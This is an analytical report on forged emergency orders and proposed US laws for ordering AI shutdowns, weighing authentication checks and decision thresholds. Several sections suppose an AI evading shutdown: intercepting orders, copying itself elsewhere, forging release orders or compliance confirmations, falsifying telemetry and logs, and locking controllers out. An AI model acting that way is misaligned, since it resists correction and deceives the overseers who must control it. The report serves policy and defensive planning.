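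The discoveries don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist future quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these standards rely on different mathematics without these weaknesses. One of NIST's signature standards uses problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. A faster way to factor large numbers, for example, wouldn't help an attacker break either.

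A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still be unsafe. In July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, one such scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK isn't one of NIST's standards, and the attack affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and watch it recover keys and sign messages of their choice.

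In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. To make the same switch, courts and police forces would have to replace keys and signing cards, and recipients would have to update the software that checks their signatures.

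During the switch from old to new signatures, a recipient that accepts either one is only as safe as the weaker method. Requiring a valid signature of each kind on every order is safer because a forger then has to defeat both. A callback to the court is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the signatures.

### The case for doubting that AI matters much

A sceptic can argue that forgers don't need AI. Hacked mailboxes were enough to deceive Discord and Revolut, a lookalike domain worked on Charter, and false identity papers worked in the cow.fi case. No published account of these cases attributes the forgers' success to AI, and the Rubio impostor, who did use it, failed.

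On this view, talk of AI distracts companies from weaknesses they could fix now. Most companies on SEARCH's list still accept police requests by email. If a company only checks the sender's address, a better-written request or a cloned voice gives the forger almost no advantage. The remedies are also the same with or without AI, starting with a callback to a number the company already has on file.

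The sceptic is right about most of the known forgeries, but the argument is less convincing as a forecast. Those forgeries succeeded against weak checks, so forgers had little reason to try anything more elaborate. If more companies start calling agencies back, forgers will have to get past a phone check, and cloned voices and automated conversations will become more useful to them. AI could also draw in people who lack the language skills or the nerve to pose as a police officer, because software could do the talking for them.

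AI helps forgers most against recipients who rely on familiar signs, such as a voice they know, a writing style they trust or a caller who seems to know the case. A small office that has dealt with the same few officials for years may feel safe for these reasons and may never have needed a formal callback rule.

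## Proposed government orders to shut down AI systems

Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would let officials order a company to shut down an AI system. Unlike a mobile network, an AI system might itself interfere with the order.

The government has already forced the shutdown of two AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic couldn't verify the nationality of so many users. The piece summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power. Roll Call reported in *AI companies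 would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the block was temporary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create an emergency order specifically for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A House record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

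The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offered such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would issue the order. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Under the bill, the Secretary must determine that "a covered incident has occurred", and the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

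Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, and attempts by the system to hide its actions from its monitors. Structured tests don't count. The department would therefore need evidence that an incident had already happened, not only a credible warning of one.

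The bill doesn't specify how an order reaches the company or how to check that it is genuine. It doesn't require a written document or a digital signature and, unlike the EU's e-Evidence rules, it doesn't make companies register a contact point for orders. Within 180 days, the department would have to publish standards for shutting down AI systems. These could cover authentication, but they would be voluntary.

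Some of the duties that follow an order could expose a forgery, but only after the system is off. The company must, "as soon as practicable", notify operators and users, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. If the company sends this confirmation to a contact it already has at the department, it will soon learn whether the department issued the order, but if it replies to the message, it may only be telling the forger that the system has been shut down.

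A company that disobeys an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance to be heard. A forger could threaten this penalty but not impose it, as with the European fines.

The bill's wording is inconsistent about forged commands. Interfering with "a lawful instruction to shut down" an AI system is a covered incident, which leaves out forged instructions. But the definition of a loss of control also mentions a system "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", without the word "lawful". An AI system that blocked a forged shutdown command to keep a hospital's service running could therefore count as out of control.

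A company can challenge an order by petitioning the Secretary within 48 hours, but "such petition does not stay such order", so the system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition is denied. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't describe a release instruction. Presumably the Secretary could withdraw an order, and a successful petition or court case would end one. But a company that received a message lifting an order would have no prescribed form to compare it with. Standard Operating Procedure 303, the older procedure for mobile networks, does have a separate process for restoring service.

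### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and California

The SAFE AI Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. Its sponsors are two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Jacobs's office, describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording covers possible future harm, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened. The office promises "due process", but the announcement doesn't explain how a company would receive, authenticate or challenge an order, or how the department would lift one.

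*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the Secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the procedures for checking orders were among the delayed measures, companies could receive genuine orders long before they had an agreed way to recognise them. The EU created a similar problem when its e-Evidence rules took effect before the IT system was ready everywhere.

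Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced around the same time, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under a licensing system, a forger could fake an approval instead of an order to stop. This would work like a false release instruction, and a company might readily believe it because it was already waiting for an answer. The MONITOR Act would also let the government block dangerous models, as would Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of these proposals was law on 4 December.

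California's recommendations of 18 November, which are not law, include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for company risk managers. Bureau of AI objected that nobody can measure whether a situation is an "emergency" in California or a "serious and immediate danger" under the SAFE AI Act, so someone has to judge.

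Vague triggers also make a forged order harder to question, because an order that only has to assert an emergency gives the recipient no specific incident to check. If the order had to describe one, the recipient could look for signs that it happened, perhaps in its own records.

The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would leave stronger state laws in place. A company could one day have to obey shutdown orders from Homeland Security, Commerce, California and other states that adopted similar laws. Each additional authority would give forgers another office to impersonate. Releases would also become more complicated, because lifting a federal order wouldn't necessarily lift a Californian one.

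### If the company can't or won't act

All these orders depend on a company that is able and willing to obey. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examined what officials could do without the company's cooperation, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI system.

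Their paper sets out six escalating responses, starting with detection. The developer or cloud provider can then disconnect the system from the network and cancel its passwords, the developer can shut down the model, and the data centre's operator can shut down the building. If those steps fail, the authorities can try to make internet companies disconnect the site, and finally have its electricity cut. The power cut comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

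Officials would first have to find where the AI system is running. This could be difficult because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so it can be done at many smaller and less visible sites. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the system, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection. Colgan and colleagues also found many legal and institutional uncertainties. They expect that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts to get a shutdown.

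In one illustrative scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware.

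The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this case. A mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the system, so the Secretary couldn't send it an order. The developer might be large enough to receive an order but couldn't carry it out.

The Brown ladder doesn't list forged orders among its reasons for failure, but the accompanying discussion raises a similar risk, that an AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the IT that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Authentication is part of that neglected work, because a shutdown order has no effect until its recipient believes it is genuine.

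A Lawfare article by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (20 October 2026), discusses the decision to shut down AI. According to its summary, it is "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Forgery isn't among these questions, but answering them would help a recipient spot a forged order, because a company can't check whether a sender has the power to give an order until the law settles who has it.

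### Two messages in one night

Suppose a cloud provider runs an AI model that hospitals and power companies use to detect intruders in their networks. At 2 a.m., with phone calls dropping and emails arriving late, the duty manager receives an order in the name of the Department of Homeland Security to shut down the model on the grounds that it is out of control. An hour later, she receives another message declaring the emergency over and instructing her to switch the model back on. She can't reach the department to check either message.

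If both messages are genuine, obeying them leaves the hospitals and power companies without one of their defences for an hour. Waiting for confirmation of the first message could do far more harm, because the model might copy itself to computers the provider doesn't control. Refusing the second message would leave customers without the service until morning.

A genuine shutdown order followed by a forged release is probably the worst of the four cases. The manager restarts a dangerous system while officials believe it is still off and may have stopped looking for new attacks. The AI Kill Switch Act would require her company to preserve the model's weights, which investigators need, but the same weights allow the system to resume where it stopped.

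If the shutdown order is forged but the release is genuine, an attacker has tricked the provider into switching off the hospitals' defences. The department learns of the outage from a customer and tells the provider to restore the service. To the manager, this correction looks just like an attempt to free a contained AI. If she rejects it, the hospitals stay exposed for longer.

If both messages are forged, the attacker gets an hour to break into the hospitals' networks and then has the service restored before the day shift arrives. The provider may record the incident as a real emergency that its staff handled well. The attacker has learned that the trick works and can use it again.

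The manager sees the same two messages in every case. The poor communications don't help her choose between them, because either a real AI attack or someone trying to prevent a callback could disrupt the phones.

She can still compare the harm from each possible mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a message is forged, *F* the harm from obeying a forgery, and *D* the harm from delaying a genuine message. Obeying at once has an expected harm of *pF*, and waiting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*, so she should obey at once if *p* is less than *D*/(*D* + *F*).

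Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running until morning does 100 units of harm and leaving a safe one switched off does 25. For the shutdown order, *D* is 100 and *F* is 25, so she should obey unless she thinks the chance of forgery is above 80 percent. For the release order, *D* is 25 and *F* is 100, so she should obey only if she thinks the chance of forgery is below 20 percent.

With these invented numbers, a provider should stop quickly and restart slowly, which matches a common intuition. Switching off when in doubt is a poor rule, however, for a system that is holding back an attack or a model that hospitals depend on heavily. If switching off the hospitals' model does 300 units of harm, the limit for the shutdown order falls to 25 percent and the limit for the release rises to 75 percent.

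Forgers would also respond to whatever rule providers adopted. If providers were known to obey doubtful shutdown orders, more people would forge them, and any given order would be more likely to be fake.

The manager may have options short of a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If the hospitals could switch to an older model that wasn't under suspicion, obeying a false order would do much less harm. The provider would have to set this up beforehand, because staff probably couldn't do it for the first time in the middle of the night.

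### When the target can reach the channel

The target of an emergency order has always had a motive to interfere with it. MG Premium suspected that the man who had lost his domains in court was behind the false release letter to Verisign. He would have had to write to Verisign as an outsider. An AI system, however, may be running on the recipient's own computers, or may have passwords to the email, logs and controls that staff would use to stop it.

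An AI that could read staff messages might learn about a shutdown order while people were still discussing whether it was real. A callback over the company's chat system would warn the AI, which could copy itself elsewhere before anyone switched it off.

An AI that could imitate people at the department and the company could send the company a false release and send the department a false confirmation that the company had carried out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the department to verify compliance through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry, the data a system reports about its own operation, is the weakest of these because the system might falsify it, while an on-site inspector is much harder to fool.

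Blocking an order may be easier than forging one. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. In that situation, a genuine order could reach the company and still achieve nothing. An AI could also hide its activity, as the agent did in the Brown example, so that no one writes an order.

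An AI system that is completely off can't write its own release order, but one that has only been slowed down or cut off from its customers is still running and may be able to send messages. A copy on someone else's computers or a human helper could also write the order, or the system could have scheduled it before the shutdown. A manager who receives a release order should therefore know exactly what she switched off.

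Nobody has reported an AI forging or blocking a government order, but the Hugging Face break-in makes it unsafe to assume an AI system can't reach the company's communications.

Companies could avoid part of the problem by having systems shut down automatically, which leaves no order for the AI to intercept. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But an attacker could try to trigger a shutdown by making normal activity look dangerous, and the monitoring AI could be fooled. Axios also pointed out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

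Another approach is to require permission to keep running. In a research proposal described on Slashdot, chips would carry a digitally signed licence that a regulator renewed periodically, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop. An AI that blocked the regulator's messages would therefore cause its own shutdown, unless it could forge a signed renewal.

The same design would let an attacker stop everyone's chips, including those defenders were using, by blocking licence renewals. The proposal warned that a badly built remote switch could become a target for criminals. Longer-lasting licences would make such an attack harder to sustain, but would also let a dangerous system run for longer after the regulator decided to stop it.

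### Immediate orders or court-checked orders

The case for immediate orders depends on how fast an AI system can spread. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. If officials must first find a judge, the order could come too late. Lieu argued in August that Congress had to act quickly because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

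Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave the decision to halt a model to a judge in Washington, who could do so only if the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department.

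Requiring a court order protects against forgery only if the recipient checks the order with the court, which Tucows didn't do in the Cologne case. Judges can also stop real officials from misusing a shutdown power, which authentication can't do. The Commerce Department did issue the export control order against Anthropic, but Rozenshtein objected that no clear standard governed it. A judge could have asked why an order about foreign users needed to cut off Americans as well.

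*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. Anthropic would be among the companies receiving such orders, so it has an interest in limiting them. The 72-hour deadline is also better suited to a planned evaluation than to stopping an agent that is already breaking into hospitals.

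Court approval needn't take days. A judge on night duty could hear an official by phone, although that call would be as vulnerable to impostors and bad connections as any other. An AI shutdown law could also borrow from the European e-Evidence rules by letting an official stop a system at once and requiring a judge to confirm the order soon afterwards.

Such a law would have to specify what happens if the judge's decision never arrives. If the shutdown lapsed automatically, anyone who could delay the hearing or block the court's message would get the system released. If it continued, a forged order could keep a hospital's defences switched off until someone reached the court. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the system off when the Secretary doesn't answer a petition, which is the safer choice if the system is dangerous. A company that has obeyed a forged order can still expose it by petitioning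 the department through a contact it already had.

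## What the cases share, where they differ, and what checks follow

There is no known forged order to shut down an AI system, so the evidence for any check comes from deceptions aimed at other targets. The table below compares twelve cases, though Hanno Böck's fake key was a test and the blocking of 1.1.1.1 may have been an accident.

One of the twelve involved Popcorn Time, a program for streaming pirated films. According to TorrentFreak's *Popcorn Time Domain Suspension Was Triggered by Falsified Court Document*, the registrar 101domain suspended popcorntime.sh because of an injunction that the Motion Picture Association had supposedly won in a federal court in Washington. Someone had altered a real injunction from a Microsoft lawsuit but left in a line about the harm to Microsoft. 101domain lifted the suspension after confirming with the court that the document was forged.

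| Case | Request | Claimed sender | Question left unanswered | Could the recipient undo it? | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, 2022: hacked police mailbox | A user's internet address history | Police officer | Who sent it? | No | Never |
| Charter, 2025: lookalike sheriff's domain | A customer's name, address and phone numbers | Police officer in Florida | Who sent it? | No | Never |
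| Revolut, 2026: genuine government address | Passport copies, bank statements | Government agency | Who sent it? | No | Never |
| dark.fail, 2021: forged German order | Transfer of three domains | Cologne district court | Who sent it? | Only with the new registrars' help | Six days for dark.fail |
| cow.fi, 2026: false identity papers | Transfer of a domain | Senior contributor to the project | Who sent it? | The domain yes, the thefts no | About 26 hours |
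| eth.limo, 2026: deceived registrar | Access to the owner's account | Member of the eth.limo team | Who sent it? | Yes | About 12 hours 42 minutes |
| Kodex, 2025: fraudulent legal order | Seizure of a domain | Not public | Who sent it? | Yes | 3 hours 53 minutes |
| Popcorn Time: altered injunction | Suspension of a domain | Film studios' trade body, with a court order | Is the text unaltered? | Yes | Less than a week |
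| Verisign, 2022: false winner's letter | Release of domains and their transfer codes | MG Premium | None, because the real winner was already in touch | Not carried out | Not needed |
| Symantec, 2017: fake private key | Revocation of a certificate | Member of the public | Do the facts justify it? | Only by issuing a new certificate | Never |
| Polish trains, 2023: false radio signal | Emergency stop | Nobody in particular | Who sent it? Do the facts justify it? | Yes | Minutes to 2.5 hours |
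| 1.1.1.1, 2024: false blackhole request | Discarding of traffic | Brazilian network | Does the sender have the power? | Yes | About 3 hours 24 minutes |

In most of these cases the recipient never established who had sent the order. It had usually checked something the forger controlled or could copy, such as an email address or the look of a document. As far as is publicly known, none of the companies that complied had first reached the supposed sender through a contact of its own.

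The cases differ most in how far the recipient could undo its mistake. False signals stopped trains on 29 August 2023, delaying them by an average of seven minutes, according to TVN24. Freezes usually lasted hours and transfers lasted days, but nobody could recall released data. Even a quick reversal can leave a loss. AMBCrypto's *CoW DAO approves voluntary refunds despite no protocol breach in domain hijack* explains that CoW DAO's payments to the people who lost money at cow.fi are a goodwill gesture that it had no legal duty to make.

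### When to act at once

The comparison of harms in the example of two messages in one night works for any order that a recipient can't yet confirm. To make forgery rates easier to include, *p* now stands for the chance that the order is genuine, rather than the chance that it is forged. *D* is the harm of not acting on a genuine order, and *F* is the harm of acting on a forged one. The recipient should act at once only if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F*/(*D* + *F*).

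Suppose that acting on a forgery does nine times as much harm as ignoring a genuine order, so *D* is 1 and *F* is 9. The threshold is then 0.9. Suppose also that 99 percent of genuine orders pass the recipient's check. The chance that a passing order is genuine depends on how common forgeries are and what share of them also pass.

| | Check passes 10 percent of forgeries | Check passes all forgeries |
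|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 orders is forged | 0.9995 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 5 orders is forged | 0.975 | 0.80 |

Only the last combination falls below the threshold. Out of 1,000 orders, 800 are genuine, and 792 of those pass. All 200 forgeries also pass, so *p* is 792/992, or about 0.80. Acting on every order that passed would do 1,800 units of harm, and acting on none of them would do 792. If the check stopped nine forgeries in ten, only 20 would get through, and acting on the orders that passed would do less harm than ignoring them.

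An address check lets every forgery through if all the forgers use compromised mailboxes. In this example, it would still stop eight orders, all from genuine officers.

Forgery rates this high do occur. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined about 700 court orders submitted to Google over four years. He found that close to 200 were forged, fraudulent or at least highly suspicious, including at least 80 outright forgeries (11 percent of the total), according to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*. But *F* may be much lower for these orders than for a request for someone's home address, because Google can restore a link it has removed. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is only 0.5.

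The rule is stricter when the recipient can check further, because *D* is then only the harm of the delay. If a 15-minute callback would show whether the order is genuine and the delay does 0.02 units of harm, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.998. Of the four combinations, only rare forgeries with a good check still justify acting without the callback.

A forger also tries to influence the recipient's estimate of *D*. The FBI described fake requests from December 2023 in which the sender claimed that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company supplied the data immediately. If such a claim raises a clerk's estimate of *D* from 1 to 20, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.31. The clerk should therefore base *D* on facts from outside the order where possible, and otherwise treat the danger as another claim to verify.

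The value of *p* is not fixed either, because forgers respond to lax checks. KrebsOnSecurity found a seller charging at least $1,000 for each successful request. At that price, if each attempt costs a hypothetical $100, a forger breaks even against a check that passes 10 percent of forgeries and makes $900 per attempt against one that passes them all. A company with few forgeries and a weak check looks safe in the table, at 0.995, but if forgers learn that the check is weak, that figure could fall towards 0.80. The company should judge its check by how many forgeries would pass if forgers tried hard, regardless of how many it receives today.

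Forgers may also try another recipient. When Popcorn Time switched to a domain registered through 1API, the registrar soon received a version of the same altered injunction.

### Confirming the order with someone else

A recipient can raise *p* by collecting contacts before it needs them. The FBI advises companies to build a strong relationship with their local FBI field office. NSTAC wanted American carriers to receive shutdown decisions that the government had already authenticated. The false letter to Verisign failed because the real winner of the lawsuit was already in contact with the company.

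A carrier that deals with one national office can keep its contact list current, but a platform can't easily do so for 18,000 American police forces. A forger can also enrol as a new contact, as criminals did on Google's portal, or take over an existing one. At Discord, the hacked mailbox was the officer's real address, so checking it against a list of email addresses wouldn't have exposed the forgery. Calling the department on a number obtained separately would have been more useful.

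A callback uses that number. The FBI recommends contacting both the sender and the originating authority when a request seems suspicious, but the best forgeries don't seem suspicious. A rule based on the consequences of complying, such as calling before every disclosure of a home address, would also catch a forgery that looked perfect.

101domain's check with the court worked, but the registrar made it only after suspending the domain. A call beforehand would have prevented the outage and probably the transfer of dark.fail. A reviewer could have rejected the altered injunction without a call, because its case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit.

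Requirements about an order's contents are a much weaker check. Tucows tells litigants to name the affected domains and the action they want, and accepts court documents from Canada, Denmark, Germany and the United States. The forged Cologne order fit that description, since it named three domains, asked for their transfer and claimed to come from Germany. Such requirements do make it easier to see whether a genuine order covers what the sender wants. Porkbun, for example, refused to transfer domains under an order addressed to registries.

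A callback takes staff time and may go unanswered at night. Forgers evade this check by supplying the phone number themselves or by persuading the agency's duty desk to confirm a false request. A callback also doesn't expose a real order that someone obtained by lying to the court. The suspicious orders in Volokh's study included some with invented defendants and others where nobody had notified the defendant. A court clerk could truthfully confirm that a judge had signed such an order.

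Requiring two approvers protects against a single mistaken or corrupt official, but the two need different evidence. Two reviewers at Tucows reading the same convincing document might both have approved it. Under the American procedure for mobile networks, the second office questions the official who asks for the shutdown. In the cow.fi case, the registry and the registrar could have acted as the two approvers, but the registrar said nothing, which let the claim succeed.

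The second approval can be automated. At eth.limo, the impostor got control of the domain's name servers but not the keys the project used to sign its domain records. eth.limo wrote that lookup services that verified the signatures returned an error instead of sending visitors to the attacker, and that it knew of no harm to users. Since March 2026, certificate issuers have also had to verify these signatures, where a domain uses them, before accepting that someone controls the domain. The attacker apparently never got a certificate for eth.limo.

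This protection relied on lookup services having stored the record that identified the right keys. If an attacker can replace that record too, the protection may last only until the stored copies expire. Requiring two human approvers usually causes delay, since both have to be available, even at three in the morning. A forger can get around this check by deceiving both approvers with the same story or by taking over a system they share.

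### Limiting what an unconfirmed order can do

When a recipient must act before getting confirmation, it can choose a step that is easy to reverse. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl registry, freezes a domain when it learns that a creditor has had it seized. According to SIDN's *Attachment and seizure of a domain name*, nobody can then cancel the domain or change its registered holder without the creditor's consent. If Tucows had frozen the three domains in a similar way, dark.fail could have stayed online while someone phoned Cologne to confirm the order.

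For data requests, the equivalent is to preserve a copy without sending it. This would have kept data from the people who deceived Discord, Charter and Revolut, but it would also keep a missing person's location from a rescuer, so it can't replace a quick callback.

A reversible step can still do serious damage, as the Kodex freeze did when it took down a portal that police used for emergencies. A forger can also use a harmless freeze to gain the staff's trust before asking for money, so staff should check the later request as if the earlier one had never happened.

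Some companies can take precautions without obeying an order. During the attack on cow.fi, the cryptocurrency lending service Aave suspended its connections to CoW Swap although Aave's own system was unaffected, according to The Cryptonomist's *CoW Swap domain hijack* (2026).

Automatic expiry limits how long a false stop can last. A Dutch seizure can expire, for example, if the creditor misses the deadline for taking the case to court. The GSMA asks governments to put an end date in network shutdown orders. The FBI similarly recommends switching off administrators' special access when they don't need it. If registrars lifted unconfirmed holds after two hours, Kodex's outage would have been about half as long.

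An expiry date on an order cannot recover data that has already been released, and it can end a genuine stop too early, especially if an attacker blocks the renewal. When the deadline passes for a system that may be dangerous, more senior staff should review the order, and the system should stay off until they decide. A forged order could then still keep the system off for a long time, so the reviewers need a way to reach the issuer and must keep trying.

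### Telling the person affected

The owner of a domain or account can often tell at once that an order makes no sense. 1API received the altered injunction against Popcorn Time from a ProtonMail address in the name of a lawyer who didn't exist. It forwarded the notice to the domain's owner and allowed 48 hours for a reply. It later told TorrentFreak that forwarding was standard policy and that it would act only on an order with legal force in Germany. 101domain suspended the domain first, and the owner had to ask why.

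When a notice arrives matters as much as whether it is sent. The impostor got into eth.limo's account at about 19:07 but didn't change the name servers until 02:23 the next morning. The team learned of the attack only when automated alerts about the outage woke them. An immediate warning to a contact the impostor couldn't alter would have given the team more than seven hours to stop the attack. Notice would also expose some real orders obtained by deceit, including those where a litigant had never told the defendant about the case.

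Notifying the affected customer also warns a genuine suspect. A kidnapper could move the victim, and a fraudster could empty an account. Website operators can switch domains, as the defendant's video sites did after MG Premium won their original ones. Forgers exploit these legitimate reasons for secrecy by adding a gag clause, which is how the Cologne forger kept Njalla from finding out.

A company that receives an order with a gag clause can ask the court to confirm both the order and the need for secrecy. If the court confirms them, the company can notify the person affected later, as Apple does after 90 days in many emergencies. By then a notice can't recover the data, but it can reveal the forgery, warn the victim and help other companies recognise the same sender.

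### When the networks are down

Callbacks, portals and electronic signatures all need working communications, which an attack or the order itself may have disrupted. A carrier that has switched off mobile service across a city can't rely on mobile phones there to confirm an order to restore it. The FBI advises organisations to keep incident response and communication plans up to date. For emergency orders, these plans need a way to authenticate the sender without the usual systems.

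One option is a printed list of codes that an official and a company exchange in person. Each code works once, for one named system and one action, so a code for stopping a system can't be used to restart it. A caller who gets three guesses at a particular six-digit code has about a three-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The official can read the code over a radio or a satellite phone, or send someone to the building with it.

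The codes don't show that the facts justify the order, and anyone who photographs a list of them can use it. Both sides have to store the lists securely, replace them regularly and practise using them. That is realistic for a few cloud providers and one national office, but not for every court and registrar in the world.

A forger can also try to push staff onto the fallback by jamming the telephones or just claiming that they are down. If the fallback is weaker than the normal route, attackers will prefer it. Staff should therefore test a few independent lines themselves before switching, and require at least as much proof on the fallback as on the normal route.

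### Stopping and releasing

Making stops easy and releases hard suits some systems but not others, as the two messages in one night showed. Let *R* be the harm of leaving a dangerous system running until someone can confirm the order, and *O* the harm of a needless outage over the same period. For a stop order, *D* is *R* and *F* is *O*, so the threshold is *O*/(*R* + *O*). For a release, the two harms are swapped and the threshold is *R*/(*R* + *O*). If *R* is nine times *O*, the recipient should obey a stop order that has more than a 10 percent chance of being genuine, but obey a release only if that chance is above 90 percent. The thresholds add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

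The dark.fail theft supports making stops easier. After the domain reached Namecheap, its owner and Njalla asked the registrar to suspend it, and Njalla also asked the .fail registry operator to have the site shut down. The false site stayed up for days before Namecheap disabled it, according to OnlineDomain's *Peter Sunde explains how a domain name was hijacked from Tucows* (2021). Each hour of delay let the thief collect more passwords and payments, whereas a mistaken suspension would have lost the directory some visitors.

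The rule fails when the attacker wants the shutdown. Whoever sent the order against Kodex wanted its domain out of action or under their control, and making it easy to stop the domain served that aim. The same would be true of a forged order to switch off an AI model that protects hospitals. If providers treat every outage as the cautious choice, an attacker can do harm just by forging an order against a service that people can't do without.

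A provider can estimate *R* and *O* for each service before any order arrives. It might then decide to stop a public chatbot on weak evidence but require a callback before changing a hospital's defences. The estimates will be rough, and *R* could be enormous for an AI system that might copy itself to other computers. But with estimates made in advance, staff don't have to rely on a stranger's description of the emergency.

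Existing release procedures differ considerably. NSTAC's outline for mobile networks uses a similar process for stopping and restoring service, which makes sense because an outage blocks emergency calls. Certificate issuers can't restore a revoked certificate. SIDN unfreezes a domain when it receives either a copy of a new court order or a written request from the party that had the domain seized. Someone could pose as that party, as the impostor did with Verisign, so the registry should confirm such a request using contact details from the original seizure.

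A stricter release check would require evidence that the original danger has passed and confirmation from the body that ordered the stop, through a contact the recipient already had. The strictest version allows no manual release. After the eth.limo attack, the domain's owners began moving it to a service with no manual account recovery, according to Index.vn's *EasyDNS confirms security failure that enabled social engineering attack on eth.limo domain*. Without manual recovery, an impostor can't gain access by persuading a support agent to recover the account, but a legitimate owner who loses the login may be locked out permanently.

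Strict release checks also make forged stop orders more harmful, because the outage lasts longer. Suppose *D* is 9 for a stop order and *F*, the harm from a false stop, is 1 if the outage lasts four hours. The threshold for stopping is then 0.1. If a stricter release check extends the outage to 24 hours and the harm grows in proportion, *F* rises to 6 and the threshold to 0.4. A provider that makes releases harder should therefore also require more evidence before it stops anything.

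The recipient can avoid some of this trade-off by treating "the danger has passed" differently from "we never sent that order". Checking the first claim requires evidence about the system, but the recipient can check the second by calling the supposed issuer as soon as it has obeyed the stop. A court or department that has no record of the order can say so in minutes, and the recipient can then restore service without judging whether an emergency is over. The recipient must make the call itself, because a forger could also write in to disown a genuine order.
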